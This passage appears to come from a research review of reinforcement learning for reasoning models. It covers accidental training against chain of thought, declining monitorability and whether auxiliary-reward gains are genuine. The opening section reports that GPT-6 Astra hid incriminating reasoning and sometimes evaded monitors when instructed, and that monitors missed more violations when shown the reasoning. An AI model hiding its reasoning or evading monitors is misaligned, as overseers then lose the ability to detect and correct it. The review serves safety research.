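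Companies have sometimes graded the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research reports that automated graders received it in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Graders also received it in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, smaller error that also affected Opus 4.6.

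OpenAI concluded that its own accident had probably done little damage. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a general measure of how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed about the same. Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence but noted that it could miss the effect of rare penalties. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in only 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only then, the average scores would hardly change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. These penalties would affect about 1.5 in every 100,000 training attempts, but there are so many attempts that even this small share could matter.

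Redwood Research also warned against focusing only on accidental grading, because training on text from earlier models and spillover from rewards on outputs could have larger effects.

Avoiding direct grading of reasoning has not been enough to keep it easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra included less incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary text, and reports that it misbehaved less than Sol overall.

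Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than GPT-5.5 Thinking or Sol. In tests that asked models to alter their reasoning in particular ways, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Months earlier, OpenAI had treated low scores on such tests as encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the study behind those scores found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. Astra's score shows that developers cannot count on that trend to continue.

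OpenAI has not shown that rewards caused the decline. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run text through some layers repeatedly, allowing more computation without written reasoning. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further.

Even seeing a model's full reasoning may not help a monitor. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the chain of thought. The institute suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. The published details don't include the number of cases or explain the increase, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped monitors. But if plausible explanations misled the monitor, rewarding models for more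 persuasive reasoning could make the problem worse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. Later that month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that no other developer had publicly agreed. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the first such limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

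## How far the reported gains can be credited to the rewards

A model that does better after training with an auxiliary reward may have improved for reasons other than that reward. Many methods begin with supervised training on worked examples, which can raise accuracy before any reward applies. Some generate more text than the baseline, during training or at test time. Others use reference solutions or plans that ordinary GRPO does not use. Some use a stronger model as the judge, and its scores can pass its knowledge to the trained model. Researchers may also try many settings for their own method and only one for the baseline.

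The cleanest comparison removes the reward and keeps everything else. The table shows how close one method of each type came to this.

| Method | Closest comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SCRL (simplification) | Same subproblems in the prompt, with a reward only for the last answer | Whether the small remaining difference is chance |
| PTA-GRPO (planning) | Same worked examples and sampling, without the plan reward | How much the gain owes to a weight that did best on the test problems |
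| DecompRL (modules) | Ordinary GRPO with the same number of generated tokens | How much comes from testing far more programs |
| RISE (self-verification) | Same problems, without the rating task | How much comes from the extra text that the model writes and trains on |

SCRL and PTA-GRPO come closest to isolating the effect of their rewards. DecompRL has no auxiliary reward to remove, so its comparison tests the whole method. RISE's comparison removes the ratings along with the reward for them. Keeping the ratings but rewarding them at random would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the ratings themselves.

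### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Random rewards are a useful control because training can raise a model's score even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same kind of problems under several rewards. One was assigned by coin flip, regardless of the response. Another was given only for a particular wrong answer that the model had often produced. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

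| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with the coin flip and the wrong answers.

Shao and colleagues found that part of the explanation was the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without. Training with the coin-flip or wrong-answer rewards made the habit more common, eventually raising it to about 90% of responses or more.

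They then rewarded every response that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right. Within 20 training steps, more than 99% of the model's responses contained code, and its accuracy rose. Simply making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" had already raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding a word can therefore work well if the word marks a habit that already helps the model being trained, but the result may not hold for other models. Rewards for reflection phrases or plans should be treated with caution if researchers have tested them on only one model family.

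Rewards assigned by coin flip can train a model, even though they should push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20% of its old value, a token at 5% can rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A token at 90% has limits of 72% and 108%, but no probability can exceed 100%, so only the lower limit restricts it. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen choices that the model already favours. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices.

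But code can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong rewards also helped a Llama model on two of the tested task types, although this model almost never wrote code before or after training.

### Memorised problems and weak baselines

The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

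| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each question. It scored 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Llama scored 2.4% on MATH-500 and 1.0% on LiveMathBench.

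Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them, rewarding answers by coin flip made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the earlier gains from random and wrong-answer rewards came from memory. But the new problems are all long calculations, so random rewards could still strengthen habits that help with competition problems. Results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, give some support to both views. In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding correct answers was clearly better on this test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

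*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model may instead have learned to solve some of these questions.

Part of the apparent gain comes from testing the untrained model with prompts that understate its ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowered its score, and that much of the improvement from training only restored what the model could already do without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), adding one worked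 example to the prompt raised the same model's score on that benchmark from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, though reinforcement learning on a single example raised it further. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has a few worked examples in its prompt.

RISE, PTA-GRPO and CRM all used Qwen models and MATH-500. The risk of crediting the rewards with gains that come from memorised answers or from fixing a poor prompt is greatest when researchers compare a trained model with an untrained one. A comparison with ordinary GRPO is safer because these problems affect both models, but an auxiliary reward could still draw out more memorised answers than the outcome reward does. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control. For an auxiliary reward, this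 could mean giving the same bonus equally often but to randomly chosen responses. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the real bonus, the rewarded feature isn't the cause.

### What the outcome reward already achieves

Rewarding correct answers can still help. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more confident in answers it already prefers. They rewarded one copy of a model for correct answers and another for responses that the original model considered likely. With the reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.3% to 66.9%. With the reward for likely responses, it peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6%. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so the model learned to write less, much as some step scores encourage short answers.

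On this test, a more thorough search for likely responses scored even higher, at 69.2%, without any training. Rewarding correct answers had a clearer advantage on harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, where it beat every method based on likelihood.

The outcome reward can also improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct answers. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up given enough attempts per problem. When the reasoning also had to be correct, it stayed behind on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with 1,024 attempts, which suggests that many of its right answers were lucky guesses. The size of the gap is uncertain because an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, though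 the researchers checked some cases by hand. A process reward should therefore be credited only with improvements in reasoning beyond those that the outcome reward produces alone.

### Reflection before and after reinforcement learning

Rewards for checking have a similar problem, since models can already do some checking before reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of its responses to MATH-500. A version fine-tuned to reason like DeepSeek-R1 did so in nearly all of them. When the researchers gave the original model the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut off just before the word "wait", it began to reflect by itself in 18.6% of cases.

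This shows that the models can reflect, but some of these reflections may be imitation, because a language model tends to continue text in the style it is given. The experiment also covers only one pair of small models and relies mainly on the word "wait". However, Zhu and colleagues could make both models reflect more or less by adjusting their internal activity along one direction. More reflection raised accuracy by up to 12% without further training, so a reward isn't the only way to achieve such a gain.

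Much of this reflection leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point where a response reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection. Over 90% of reflections kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

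A high rate of confirmation can be appropriate, because a model whose first answer is usually right should usually confirm it. The count also leaves out any checks before the first answer. Reflection after that answer does improve accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

The table shows what training changes, which is the more important result for rewards. It divides two models' gains from reinforcement learning into the part due to better first answers and the part due to better use of reflection.

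| Model | Gain from first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1, 7 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1, 32 billion parameters | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

Supervised training had the same effect. Models that learned from solutions with more reflection became more accurate, but almost entirely on their first answers. Choosing solutions in which reflection had corrected an error made no difference. As the share of such solutions went from 0% to 100%, a Llama model's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%. A reward for checking could therefore raise accuracy without making checks any better at finding errors, so researchers should report first-answer accuracy separately.

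*SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, takes a more favourable view of visible reflection. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics before adding programming problems. The mathematics stage produced longer responses with more rechecking and backtracking, which they treat as reasoning skill that carries over to code. With an early version of this two-stage training, the model scored 44.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.5% when it trained on both subjects together. That difference is only about one problem out of 30, and neither the score nor the longer responses show that the rechecking corrected any errors.

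### How much of a gain could be chance

Small tests make it hard to tell whether a reward helped. If a model solves 30% of the problems in a 30-problem AIME, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or about 8 points. The score would typically vary by this much if the organisers had chosen 30 other problems of the same kind. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of problems, the standard error is about 12 points, so a gain of 2 points says almost nothing.

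Having the model attempt each problem many times removes only part of the error in its average score. Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, for an average of 30%. The standard error falls from 8.4 points with one attempt per problem to 6.4 with 32, because the score still depends on which problems are in the test. *SRPO* reports 50.0% on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's comparable model, a gap of less than one problem.

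Testing both models on the same problems helps more, provided that researchers compare them problem by problem. If $b$ problems are solved only by the new model and $c$ only by the old one, the standard error of the difference on $n$ problems is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose the old model solves 250 of 500 problems and the new one solves 260. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the gain. If the new model solved 30 problems that the old one missed, and missed 20 that the old one solved, comparing them problem by problem lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. The 2-point gain is less than two standard errors either way. With the same rate of disagreement, the problem-by-problem comparison would need about 1,000 problems for a 2-point gain to reach two standard errors.

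Averages over several benchmarks can hide this uncertainty. If AIME and MATH-500 have equal weight, one AIME problem moves the average as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems.

Even a convincing paired result shows only that one trained model is better than another. Training involves random choices, so a second run with the same reward would give a different model. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. With five runs for each reward, the standard error falls to 0.9. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping and rewarded Qwen at random, its performance improved in some runs and got worse in others by chance, so a single run could have suggested either that random rewards help or that they hurt.

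### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Most public experiments use small models because reinforcement learning is expensive. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of training with answer checks use models with at most 32 billion parameters. Among experiments with auxiliary rewards, the main exceptions are DeepSeek's proof models and Kimi K2.5, but their reports don't isolate the effect of the reward.

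The tasks are also narrow, mostly competition mathematics, programming problems with tests, and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Results don't always carry over even between these. *LUMOS* (2026) compares supervised training with RLVR for OLMo2 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. RLVR had a consistent advantage in mathematics but not in programming. With four attempts per problem, the largest model scored slightly higher on both programming benchmarks after supervised training than after RLVR, by 0.6 and 3.0 points. These differences could be chance, since the benchmarks have only 164 and 500 problems. Wen and colleagues, however, found that RLVR helped two 7-billion-parameter models solve more programming problems on LiveCodeBench, even when the models were allowed many attempts.

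Much less is known about the most capable models. *SRPO* noted in 2025 that the technical reports on leading reasoning models left their core training methods largely undisclosed. Unless the companies that train these models publish comparisons, outsiders can't tell whether a gain of a few points in a 7-billion-parameter model would grow, shrink or disappear in the most capable ones.
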